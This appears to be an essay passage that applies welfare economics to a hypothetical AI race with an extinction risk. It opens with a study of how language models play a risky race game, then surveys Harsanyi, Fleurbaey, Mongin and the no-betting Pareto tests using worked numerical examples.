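In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
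| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than most of the models did. Of the eleven common patterns in the sequences, people produced all eleven, while three cautious ones covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

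In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front, which fits the falling-behind account. The pattern reversed when the researchers told the model that its company's executive was comfortable with large gambles. It then chose the unsafe option 50% of the time in last place and 63% in front. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

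It is also unclear how much the models were weighing the risks. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff of a choice 17% of the time.

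## If all racers agree on the odds, does their agreement justify the race?

Suppose A and B both accept the gamble at a 20% risk of extinction and agree on the odds. Assume for now that they are the only people at risk and that neither overestimates its chances. An outsider, such as a government, has to decide whether their agreement makes the race a good choice.

Welfare economists evaluate such a choice in two ways. Under the ex ante approach, they work out each person's expected utility and then judge how good those expectations are for the group. Under the ex post approach, they judge how good each possible ending would be for the group and then average those judgements using the probabilities. Both methods apply before the race begins, so the name "ex post" wrongly suggests hindsight, as Adler and Sanchirico (2006) warn in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. An outsider who cares only about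 total well-being gets the same answer from both methods. If she also cares about equality, she has to choose between what Adler and Sanchirico call "the equality of prospects" and "the prospects for equality".

Some of the rules below use square roots, which don't work for negative payoffs, so this section adds 100 to every payoff. The pause is now worth 100 to each racer, winning 200, losing 80 and extinction 0. Each racer's expected utility from the race is 112, and the shift doesn't change either racer's choice. The section also assumes that A's and B's numbers measure well-being on a common scale, which expected utility theory alone doesn't guarantee.

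### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for respecting the agreement comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So do society's preferences. And society follows the Pareto principle: it is indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and it prefers an option that someone prefers and nobody opposes. As Mongin and Pivato set it out, society must then value a lottery at

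aU(A) + bU(B) + c,

where U(A) and U(B) are the two people's expected utilities, a and b are positive weights, and c is a constant.

Under the Pareto principle, the social value of a lottery depends only on people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries people will face, each person's expected utility is halfway between that person's expected utilities from the two lotteries. The social value must also be halfway between the social values of the two lotteries, because society follows expected utility too. The only function of people's expected utilities that always meets this condition is a weighted sum plus a constant.

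Any such sum is higher with the race, whatever the weights, because the race raises each racer's expectation from 100 to 112. Harsanyi's verdict therefore doesn't depend on comparing A's gains with B's. Because A and B assign the same probabilities, adding their expectations gives the same result as averaging the totals over the possible endings, so the two schools agree.

The theorem assumes that society should respect unanimous expectations, so it can't prove that society should. But it does show that an outsider who wants to give extra weight to whoever is worse off must either stop following expected utility or sometimes overrule a choice that everyone prefers. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) interpret this result as evidence of a conflict between rationality, the ex ante Pareto principle and equity.

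In his second argument, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and who would therefore choose whatever gives people the highest average utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up utilities, a step that earlier utilitarians took for granted. In an even race, A and B are already in the observer's position. Neither knows who will win, so each faces a 40% chance of 200, a 40% chance of 80 and a 20% chance of 0, as the observer would.

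Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this device because it ignores the separateness of persons. One person can accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but a larger gain for A does not make up for B's loss. Amartya Sen questioned whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure how well off people are, rather than just how they gamble. Two racers may both assign victory a utility of 200, one because it would benefit enormously and the other because it likes taking risks. Mongin and Pivato think this objection shows only that the utilities might not measure well-being. Further assumptions could connect the two.

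Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) prove in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that it is hard to leave attitudes to risk out of the comparison. Suppose that a bold racer and a cautious one want the same things and differ only in their willingness to gamble. It seems natural to count them as equally well off if they end up with the same result. They are then equally well off however the race ends, so by statewise dominance the race is equally good for both. By the same reasoning, the pause is equally good for both. But the bold racer prefers the race and the cautious one prefers the pause, so if we respect their preferences, we get a contradiction. An outsider has to give up dominance, respect for each racer's own choices, or the idea that willingness to gamble doesn't affect how well off a racer is once the result is known.

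### A fair chance of winning

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that Harsanyi's sum ignores fairness. In his example, someone has a prize and can either give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The first two rows of the table show these options, with the numbers Fleurbaey uses.

| Option | Heads: Ann | Heads: Bob | Tails: Ann | Tails: Bob |
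|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Share it equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both win or neither does | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total in each of the first two rows is 4 however the coin lands, so Harsanyi's rule ranks them equally if Ann and Bob have equal weights. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He concluded that society should not always maximise expected utility.

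An AI race can be unfair in the same way. Suppose someone rigged the race so that A would win whenever the world survived. A's expected utility would be 160 and B's 64, so the average would still be 112. The race would also still end with either one winner and one loser or two deaths. B accepts the even race and would refuse the rigged one, but an outsider who looked only at the outcomes, and not at who got which, would see no difference between them.

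Ex ante egalitarians do see a difference, because they give extra weight to people with poor expectations. They prefer the coin toss to giving Ann the prize, and the even race to the rigged one. Since A and B have the same expectations in the even race, they don't object to its fairness, and they approve of it.

Harsanyi replied that society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen noted that this begs the question, since Diamond's example was meant to test those standards. John Broome gave a better answer: a fair chance may itself be good for Bob. If so, losing after a fair toss is less bad for him than being passed over, and the two zeros in the table should be different numbers. Fleurbaey accepts this answer but leaves how to measure the value of a fair chance to later research. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) return to the problem in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness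 in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

A further difficulty is that expectations change. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, Bob's prospects are poor again, and it may seem fairer to toss it a second time. Similarly, an outsider who gave absolute priority to the racer with the worse expectation would approve of the even race at the start, when both expect 112, but would want to stop it a year later, once one racer was well ahead and the other's expectation had fallen to 83.2. Defenders of the ex ante view reply that the outsider may consider the chances people had earlier, so one fair toss is enough.

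### When every ending is worse

Fleurbaey's main objection to ex ante egalitarianism uses an example about climate change with two possible outcomes. In one, people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without the change. But everyone has a good chance of being among the winners, so nobody's expected utility falls. An ex ante egalitarian therefore considers the change harmless, even though she knows she will judge the result a catastrophe.

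For instance, suppose everyone has 100 now, and the change would leave half the world with 150 and the other half with 50. If each half is equally likely to gain, everyone still expects 100. But an outsider who prefers 100 for everyone to a world divided between 150 and 50 can be certain she will dislike the outcome.

Fleurbaey therefore requires social choices to satisfy statewise dominance. He defends this requirement by imagining an adviser who shares the outsider's values and knows what will happen. If the adviser would recommend the same option in every state, the outsider already knows what the advice would be and should follow it.

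Dominance applies to A and B's race only if the outsider prefers an outcome with both racers at 100 to one with the winner at 200 and the loser at 80. If she does, she must reject the race, even though both racers want it.

Ex post egalitarians accept that they will sometimes overrule everyone. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, one policy gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, with even odds, and the other gives 400 to each. Both people would choose the first policy, which gives each 450 on average. But it is certain to create a large inequality, so an outsider who cares enough about equality will choose the second. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post rule that favours equality conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle in some cases. They conclude that people who care about equality and judge policies only by well-being should give up that principle.

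Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain why unanimous agreement might carry so little weight. In another version of their example about failing sight, the benefactor, Teresa, is treating two children, Adam and Bill. The safe medicine would leave both at 0.8. The gamble would leave one at 1 and the other at 0.65, with each equally likely to do better, so each child's expected outcome is 0.825. Suppose Teresa would choose the safe medicine if she knew which child the gamble would favour, whichever child it was. Then she should choose it now, without knowing.

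Each child's guardian would prefer the gamble, but only because the guardian doesn't know how it will turn out. With full information, the guardians would disagree. Likewise, A and B would never both want the race if they knew how it would end.

Agreement can also depend on how the racers are described. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete, and that the most promising way to complete it is to require an improvement under every suitable description. Described by name, racers A and B each expect 112. But whoever does worse in the race has an 80% chance of 80 and a 20% chance of 0, an expected value of 64. If "whoever does worse" is a suitable description, the race is not an improvement for everyone. The difficulty with this requirement is that few gambles would meet it.

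### Four ways to score the race

The simplest ex post egalitarian rule takes the square root of each person's utility, adds the results and averages the total over the possible endings. Square roots rise more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. For A and B, the race scores 0.8 × (√200 + √80) = 18.5 and the pause scores 2 × √100 = 20, so the rule rejects the race.

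Fleurbaey objects that a rule of this kind overrules people even when there is no inequality. Suppose A and B agreed to share the prize, so that each would get 140 if the world survived and 0 if it didn't. Their outcomes would always be equal, and each would still expect 112. Yet the shared race scores 0.8 × 2 × √140 = 18.9, still below 20. The square roots were meant to penalize inequality, but they also penalize risk more than the racers do.

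His solution is to convert each outcome into its equally-distributed equivalent, the amount that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, this is

((√u + √v)/2)²,

where u and v are the two racers' utilities. For 200 and 80, the average of the square roots is 11.54, and its square is 133.2. The outsider would therefore give up almost 7 points of the average, which is 140, to remove the gap between winner and loser. If both racers have the same utility, the equivalent is that utility, so the rule adds no extra caution about risks that they share equally.

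Fleurbaey proves that an outsider has to rank options by the expected value of this equivalent if she accepts dominance, follows unanimous preferences when nothing is uncertain, and follows unanimous expectations when everyone has the same outcome in every state. She can still choose how strongly she dislikes inequality. As that dislike grows, the equivalent moves from the average utility towards the utility of whoever is worst off.

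| Rule | If A or B wins | If both die | Race | Pause | Verdict | Accepts risks below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 140 | 0 | 112 | 100 | Race | 28.6% |
| Equally-distributed equivalent, with square roots | 133.2 | 0 | 106.6 | 100 | Race | 25.0% |
| Worst-off | 80 | 0 | 64 | 100 | Pause | None |
| Sum of square roots | 23.1 | 0 | 18.5 | 20 | Pause | 13.4% |

Of the four rules, only the worst-off rule judges every possible ending of the race to be worse than the pause. For an outsider who accepts this rule, the race is like Fleurbaey's example of climate change. The sum of square roots also ranks the race below the pause, but only because of the risk, since it ranks the outcome with a winner and a loser above the pause.

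A moderate dislike of inequality can also be enough to reject the race. If the outsider uses the harmonic mean, which penalises low values more heavily than square roots do, the outcome with one winner is equivalent to 114.3 each and the race scores 91.4. If she instead gives the worse-off racer three-quarters of the weight, as in a rule based on the Gini index of inequality, the race scores 88. Fleurbaey shows that rules with fixed weights of this kind follow unanimous expectations whenever the same people are better off in every outcome, but they don't have to do so for A and B, since either could end up ahead of the other.

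The result for the sum of square roots also depends on where the scale begins. If we had added 200 to the original payoffs instead of 100, the sum would be 28.6 for the race and 28.3 for the pause, and this rule would favour the race. The shift would not change what A or B would choose, or the results of the other three rules. So the sum of square roots ranks the race below the pause partly because we set extinction at zero, and anyone who relies on that ranking needs a reason for setting it there.

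### Extinction is an equal outcome

If A and B both die, both have 0, so the race's worst ending contains no inequality for egalitarians to object to. The race scores 5.4 points lower under the equally-distributed equivalent than under the average, and the whole difference comes from the endings in which one racer wins.

Under the worst-off rule, the race would be unacceptable even with no risk of extinction, because the loser would still get 80 instead of 100. If A and B shared the prize equally, the race would score 112 and become acceptable, although the risk of extinction would still be 20%. It would be acceptable even if the loser got only slightly more than 125. An egalitarian could therefore drop her objection to the race after a deal about money or power that does nothing to make AI safer.

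Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge a similar limit to their argument about Adam and Bill. It doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together, just as it doesn't apply to a single child. In the last row of Ann and Bob's table, they either both win or both lose. An outsider who knew the result would know whether the gamble was a good one, but she can't work that out in advance.

A dislike of inequality can even make shared deaths look better than separate ones. For example, A and B might each have 100 and face one of two dangers. The first has a 20% chance of killing both. The second has a 40% chance of killing exactly one, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Each therefore has a 20% chance of dying either way, and both dangers score 80 under the average rule. With square roots, the equally-distributed equivalent is 80 for the first but only 70 for the second, because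 the second might leave one racer dead and the other alive. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, also conclude from a similar example that Fleurbaey's rule favours the risk that concentrates deaths in a single disaster.

This pattern also affects which dangers ex post egalitarians consider most urgent. Mongin and Pivato report that ex post egalitarianism typically calls for more spending on risks such as terrorist attacks and pandemics, which threaten many people but severely harm only a few. It gives no such priority to a danger that kills everyone equally.

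However, extinction is no longer an equal outcome once the comparison includes someone who is already dead. Suppose a third person had a life worth 100 and died before the race began. Nothing A and B do can affect this person, but if A and B die in the race, they end up much worse off than the third person. With square roots, the equally-distributed equivalent of the race falls to 99.5, while that of the pause remains at 100, so the verdict changes from accepting the race to rejecting it.

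It seems strange for the decision to depend on how well a dead person lived, and Fleurbaey treats this as a serious problem for his approach. One could require society to follow a group's expectations when the group shares a risk equally and nobody else is affected. But he proves that this requirement and dominance together lead back to a weighted sum of utilities. An outsider who finds both principles compelling has to give up her concern for equality, and she reaches Harsanyi's conclusion from weaker assumptions than his.

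### Is it worse to die together?

A more direct objection to the race is that society should take special care to avoid catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich call this attitude catastrophe aversion and define it by comparing risks with the same expected number of deaths. Someone averse to catastrophe prefers the deaths to be spread over separate events, while someone who accepts catastrophe prefers a small chance of many deaths at once.

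None of the rules in the table is averse to catastrophe in this sense. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, find that the standard utilitarian and egalitarian rules all lack this aversion, as does ordinary cost-benefit analysis. To be averse to catastrophe, an outsider must make each additional loss count for more as the total grows. She could, for example, take the square root of the racers' average utility in each ending. The race would then score 0.8 × √140 = 9.5 and the pause √100 = 10, so she would reject the race because of the extinction risk rather than the gap between winner and loser.

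The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose we replaced the 20% chance that A and B both die with a 40% chance that only A dies. The expected number of deaths would still be 0.4, and the two could no longer die together. But A would bear all the risk, which is hard to defend as an improvement.

Surveys also give limited support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's review, 13 suggest that people accept catastrophe, 3 suggest that they are averse to it and 3 are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

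These results are weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Wording also made a large difference. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of people chose to gamble with 600 lives when the question described the options in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the safe option when it described lives saved. People also find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, so some may have accepted catastrophe because they failed to grasp its scale. And a study of nuclear power, which people particularly dread, did find catastrophe aversion.

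Two examples in the review suggest why opinions vary. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. He thought they should travel together, since each has the same chance of surviving either way, and sharing a plane makes them unlikely to have to mourn one another. The US president and vice president, however, travel separately because the country would suffer if it lost both at once.

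In the second example, the extra harm falls on people who are not on the plane. This fits Fleurbaey's suspicion that people want to avoid catastrophes mainly because the victims' deaths would harm later generations. If that is right, the remedy is to count those generations directly. If only A and B are at stake, two deaths in one disaster are no worse than two separate deaths, and their own expectations already account for all of the danger.

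Someone might reject this argument because they value the survival of the group for its own sake, or think that the end of a civilisation is a loss beyond the deaths of its members. On either view, part of what makes the race bad is not a loss to A or B, so their agreement can't settle how much that part matters.

### The charge of paternalism

An outsider who rejects the race overrules two adults who understand the risk and want to take it. The charge of paternalism is strongest when she objects to the risk they share. If A and B split the prize equally, they fare equally well in every outcome, and both would accept a 20% risk of extinction. To reject that race, she has to be more cautious with their lives than they are. If she says they undervalue their lives, she is disputing their preferences and can't base her case on equality.

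An outsider has a better reply when her concern is the gap between winner and loser. Fleurbaey argues that welfare economists normally give informed preferences priority over uninformed ones. The outsider knows that the coin toss would produce a loser, though not who it would be. When she prefers equal shares, she sides with the preference that person would have after learning the result.

This reply has limits. People would also see insurance and careers differently if they knew how their choices would turn out, but we usually let them decide on the information they have. Public bodies often decide on people's behalf in the same way. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that more women would die early of undiagnosed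 cancer as a result. An ex post egalitarian might have decided differently, but it is hard to see the recommendation as a failure to respect the women it affected.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children partly because, as they acknowledge, respect for adults' autonomy might give a stranger a reason to follow the adults' expectations. The racers, A and B, are more like adults than children. If B loses fairly, A can point out that B knowingly took the same chance and would have kept the prize if it had won.

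Autonomy also limits what an outsider may do about a race she judges to be a mistake. She can think a mountaineer is taking a foolish risk without thinking anyone should stop the climb. Likewise, a low score for the race does not by itself justify forbidding it if A and B are risking only their own lives. This defence does not apply if the race also endangers people who did not choose the risk.

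## Does agreement count when each racer expects to win?

So far, A and B have agreed on who is likely to win. Real rivals often disagree, partly because people tend to rate themselves highly. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, cites a finding that 94% of university professors think they are better at their jobs than their average colleague.

Racers are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If A and B each put their own chance at 80%, assuming the world survives, at least one of them must be wrong.

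Mutual optimism can lead both racers to accept a gamble they would refuse if they agreed on the odds. At a 40% risk of extinction, each expects

0.6 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20) − 0.4 × 100 = 5.6

from racing, so both prefer the race to the pause. At even odds, each would expect −16. No other shared odds would suit them both either, because each needs at least a 72% chance of winning to accept the race. Their optimism raises the highest risk that both accept from 28.6% to 43.2%.

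The racers' confidence can also rule out a safer bargain. At a 20% risk, each racer values the race at 40.8 by its own estimate. Both turn down the slow lottery with a 5% risk, because it is worth only 33 to each at even odds. Adjusting the lottery's odds doesn't help, because each would want at least a 57% chance of winning, and only one of them can have that. The slow lottery is no longer a Pareto improvement on the race, and only the racers' confidence has changed.

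The racers would still agree to slow down if each expected to keep its advantage on the slower schedule, since each would then value that schedule at 67.2. They might therefore support a vague agreement but not a precise one with odds they could both check.

### A duel at dawn

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each therefore wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six (about 83%), and each believes it is at least 85%. Both prefer the duel, so under the usual Pareto principle, society should prefer it too.

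The gentlemen disagree about who should win and about who will win, and the two disagreements offset each other, so both agree to go ahead. Under any shared belief about who will win, at least one of them would back down.

Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that the two gentlemen's agreement to duel is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should stop it. In a smaller example from the 2001 draft of *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Mary prefers coffee to tea and picks a cup that she thinks contains coffee, but everyone else is sure that it contains tea. Taking that cup is formally a Pareto improvement, since Mary prefers it and the others don't mind which cup she takes, yet it would be odd for society to recommend it on those grounds.

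In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity because people agree on a choice for reasons that contradict one another. He argues that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for an option isn't enough because they may have overlooked some of its consequences. If the observer may not add reasons of her own, she has only theirs. Since those reasons contradict one another, she isn't committed to the choice they agree on or to the opposite one.

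Mongin illustrates this with a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects foreign goods and customs to replace the old way of life, and welcomes that. The other expects the bridge to make life slightly more convenient while leaving the old way of life intact. In Mongin's view, an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

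A and B are in a similar position at a 40% risk. A wants to race because it expects A to win, and B wants to race because it expects B to win. An outsider can't accept both reasons. Both racers may still be rational, since Mongin assumes that people are rational and can defend their preferences, and shows that spurious agreement is common even then. In the standard theory, if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

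At a 20% risk, both racers would prefer the race to the pause even if they thought they were equally likely to win, so their agreement doesn't depend on their contradictory beliefs. Mongin would still have doubts, because he thinks unanimity can be spurious even when people agree on the probabilities, and A and B want different outcomes from the race.

Most economists who have tried to repair the Pareto principle do not go that far. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In the first, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third, so each expects to turn a dollar into $1.33. The first trade raises no difficulty because tastes can't be wrong,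 but the second does because Ann and Bill can't both be right about the chance.

### Averaging the racers' beliefs

The paper that introduced the duel proposes a Pareto condition restricted to lotteries, which it defines as options where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. When everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. The condition doesn't apply to the race between A and B, because they disagree about who will win. It would apply if they agreed to share the prize equally. Each would then get 40 if the world survived, whoever finished first, and both would refuse the race at a 40% risk.

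The condition still affects the race indirectly. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a society that maximises expected utility meets the condition only if its utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, society gives A and B even odds and keeps the 40% risk estimate, since both racers agree on it. It rejects the race because each racer has an expected loss of 16.

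The theorem doesn't require equal weights, or even positive ones. A society that adopted A's beliefs and gave A's utility more than 87% of the weight would approve the race. But a society that considers the racers equally likely to win would reject the race however it weights their utilities, because under that belief racing lowers both racers' expected utility.

### Looking for a belief they could share

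*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* sets a weaker test. One option passes over another if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it if they all shared some single belief. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The oil bet fails because Ann gains only if the chance of a high price is above a half, and Bill gains only if it is below.

Other disagreements are harmless. Agnes puts the chance that her start-up will succeed at 90%, while her investor Barry puts it at 30%. He provides $1 million in return for half the profit, which gives him an expected gain if the chance of success is above about 18%. The deal passes the test because both would want it under either person's beliefs.

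The race at a 40% risk also passes. If A and B both believed that there was no risk of extinction and that the odds of winning were even, each would expect a payoff of 40. At even odds, any shared estimate of the risk below 28.6% would also be enough. The race passes even though both racers believe the risk is 40%.

Gilboa and colleagues allow beliefs that nobody holds. They reason that once it is clear that someone is wrong, everyone might be. They also want to withhold approval only when no belief could justify the choice. A regulator who knows the payoffs can apply their test without knowing what anyone believes. They imagine her asking the parties to a financial deal for a shared belief under which all of them would gain. A and B could satisfy her only by citing a lower risk than either believes.

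The test has the same effect in one of the paper's examples. Abigail and Bart can each keep $2 or put it into a joint project. The project pays $3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in the first state, the reverse in the second, and $4 to each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both want to invest. The project passes the test because of the third state, which both consider impossible.

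Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, also requires the shared belief to keep any probability on which everyone agrees. In his example, Alice and Bob bet on what a pillow is filled with. They agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, in which case both would profit, but they disagree about the chances of feather and polyester. Both would gain from the bet if they believed that the chance of goose down was 70%, so the no-betting test approves it. Qu's test does not approve it, because the shared belief must keep the chance of goose down at 10%. He reasons that people's disagreements justify interference, so an outsider has no such ground for replacing beliefs they share.

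Qu's test blocks the race at a 40% risk. The racers' payoffs add up to 80 if the world survives and −200 if it doesn't, so their expected total is 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 200 = −32. With the risk fixed at 40%, this total doesn't depend on who is more likely to win, so at least one racer must have a negative expected payoff under any shared belief about who will win. At a 20% risk, the race passes the test because both racers would accept it if each were equally likely to win.

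### Would you advise your rival to race?

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, called Unanimity Pareto. Everyone must gain by every person's beliefs, not only their own. In the paper's example, Ann tells her father about a bet with Bill. He points out that if she trusts her own estimate, she must think Bill is making a mistake, and she should have told him not to bet.

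By this standard, neither optimistic racer is acting in good faith. If A is right about the odds, B's expected loss is 37.6 at a 40% risk and 16.8 at a 20% risk. The race at a 20% risk meets the standard only if neither racer puts its own chance of winning above 62.5%. A race can therefore fail the standard because both racers are optimistic, even when they would still race without that optimism.

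In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) look instead for losses that occur no matter whose beliefs are right. Their main example is another bet about a pillow, between Joe and Bob. Each is 90% sure of winning $100 from the other. They have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner pays $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

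In the first version of their test, a planner adds up everyone's expected utility using one shared belief, then repeats the sum for every belief she considers reasonable. The reasonable beliefs are normally the individuals' own beliefs and all weighted averages of them. An option is belief-neutral superior to another if its total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. At a 40% risk, the pause is belief-neutral superior to the race, because A and B lose 32 between them in the race whoever is the favourite.

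This test can rank the pause above the race even though both racers prefer to race, whereas the other tests based on a shared belief can only fail to approve a choice that the racers want. But it requires a common scale for A's and B's utilities. If the planner gave A more than 87% of the weight, the race would be better than the pause under A's beliefs and worse under B's, so the test couldn't rank them.

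The second version avoids fixed weights. It counts an option as inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement on it, though the alternative can differ between beliefs. If the planner adopts A's beliefs at a 40% risk, both racers would do better with a pause and a payment worth 20 from B to A. If she adopts B's beliefs, the payment goes the other way. This works only if the racers have something to pay with, which might be difficult if their goal is to shape the future.

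Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a way to avoid the problem with the slow lottery. When the race carries a 20% risk, A and B both reject a slow schedule with even odds. But whatever odds of winning the planner assigns them in the race, she would judge both better off under a slow schedule with the same odds and a 5% risk. The race is therefore inefficient by the second version of the test, even though the optimistic racers prefer it to any slow schedule with fixed odds.

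### When the race is only a bet

A and B pass the no-betting test easily because each would gain much more by winning than they would give up by losing. If the loser's payoff were −120 instead of −20, perhaps because the winner would take everything the loser had, their payoffs would add up to −20 if either won and −200 if both died. Since the total is negative in every final state, it is negative under every shared belief, and at least one racer must have a negative expected payoff. Even in a perfectly safe race with even odds, each would have an expected payoff of −10.

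Such a race is a pure bet, like the duel, but both racers can still accept it if each is confident of winning. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, racers who each put their own chance of winning at 80% would expect a payoff of 24.8. At a 40% risk, each would need to put its chance at about 85% or more to accept, much like the gentlemen in the duel.

The table compares the tests when each racer puts their own chance of winning at 80%. The averaged and belief-neutral tests weight A and B equally, and the belief-neutral test is the version that adds up utilities.

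| Test | 40% risk | 20% risk | 20% risk, losing costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Pareto principle | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Restricted Pareto condition | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Averaged beliefs | Rejects | Approves | Rejects |
| No-betting Pareto | Approves | Approves | Withholds approval |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | Withholds approval | Approves | Withholds approval |
| Unanimity Pareto | Withholds approval | Withholds approval | Withholds approval |
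| Belief-neutral test | Rejects (−32) | Approves (+24) | Rejects (−56) |

A racer's willingness to bet can also reveal its beliefs. When the loser's loss is 120, an observer who knows the payoffs and sees both racers accept can be sure that they disagree about the odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* includes a proof that a bookmaker could use such information to design a bet that the parties would accept and that would guarantee her a profit. When the loser's loss is only 20, the observer can't be sure, because A and B might share the belief that the AI is safe.

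The no-betting test depends heavily on which final states the observer counts as possible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a bet can pass if someone adds a state in which everyone enjoys "eternal bliss", even if every bettor assigns that state zero probability. This is a serious weakness for judging an AI race, because many people hope that superintelligence will bring something close to that. If the observer included a state in which the winner shared enough for both racers to get 100, the race would pass the test even if losing normally left a racer 120 worse off.

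Approving a race in stages could also weaken the test. Gayer and colleagues show that each change in a series can pass the no-betting test even though no shared belief supports the overall change. They prove that a series of trades can't add up to a pure bet in this way if the trades only redistribute a fixed total. An AI race changes the total, so their proof doesn't cover it.

### Agreeing on the risk for opposite reasons

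A and B can agree on the risk of extinction for contradictory reasons, yet several of the tests treat that risk as settled because they agree on it. Suppose A thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and B's has a 30% chance, while B thinks the reverse. If each puts its own chance of finishing first at 80%, each calculates a total risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

Qu's test would keep that 14%, and averaging the racers' beliefs would too. But if each racer is right about its rival's AI and wrong about its own, the risk is 30% whoever wins. A and B would refuse the race at that risk if they had even odds of winning. They agree on 14% because each is optimistic about the safety of its own AI as well as about its chance of winning.

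People can also agree on the wrong probability without any of them making a mistake. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. If a tenth of the balls are white, someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white and the total is certainly even, although the average of their answers is still 10%.

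The same could happen with a safety estimate. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail. A has secretly discovered that the first will fail, B has secretly discovered that the second will fail, and each thinks the other safeguard has a 40% chance of failing. Both report a 40% risk of disaster, but anyone who knew what both of them know would consider disaster certain.

Mongin and Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance and use it to argue against averaging people's beliefs. They propose that society form its own probabilities on disputed questions, independently of the individuals' estimates. But their proposal keeps the probabilities on which everyone agrees, so it wouldn't correct the 40% in this example.

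The no-betting test allows that A and B may be wrong about the risk, but only in a way that favours racing. The race passes if a lower risk than they believe would justify it, even if a higher risk would make it a terrible idea.

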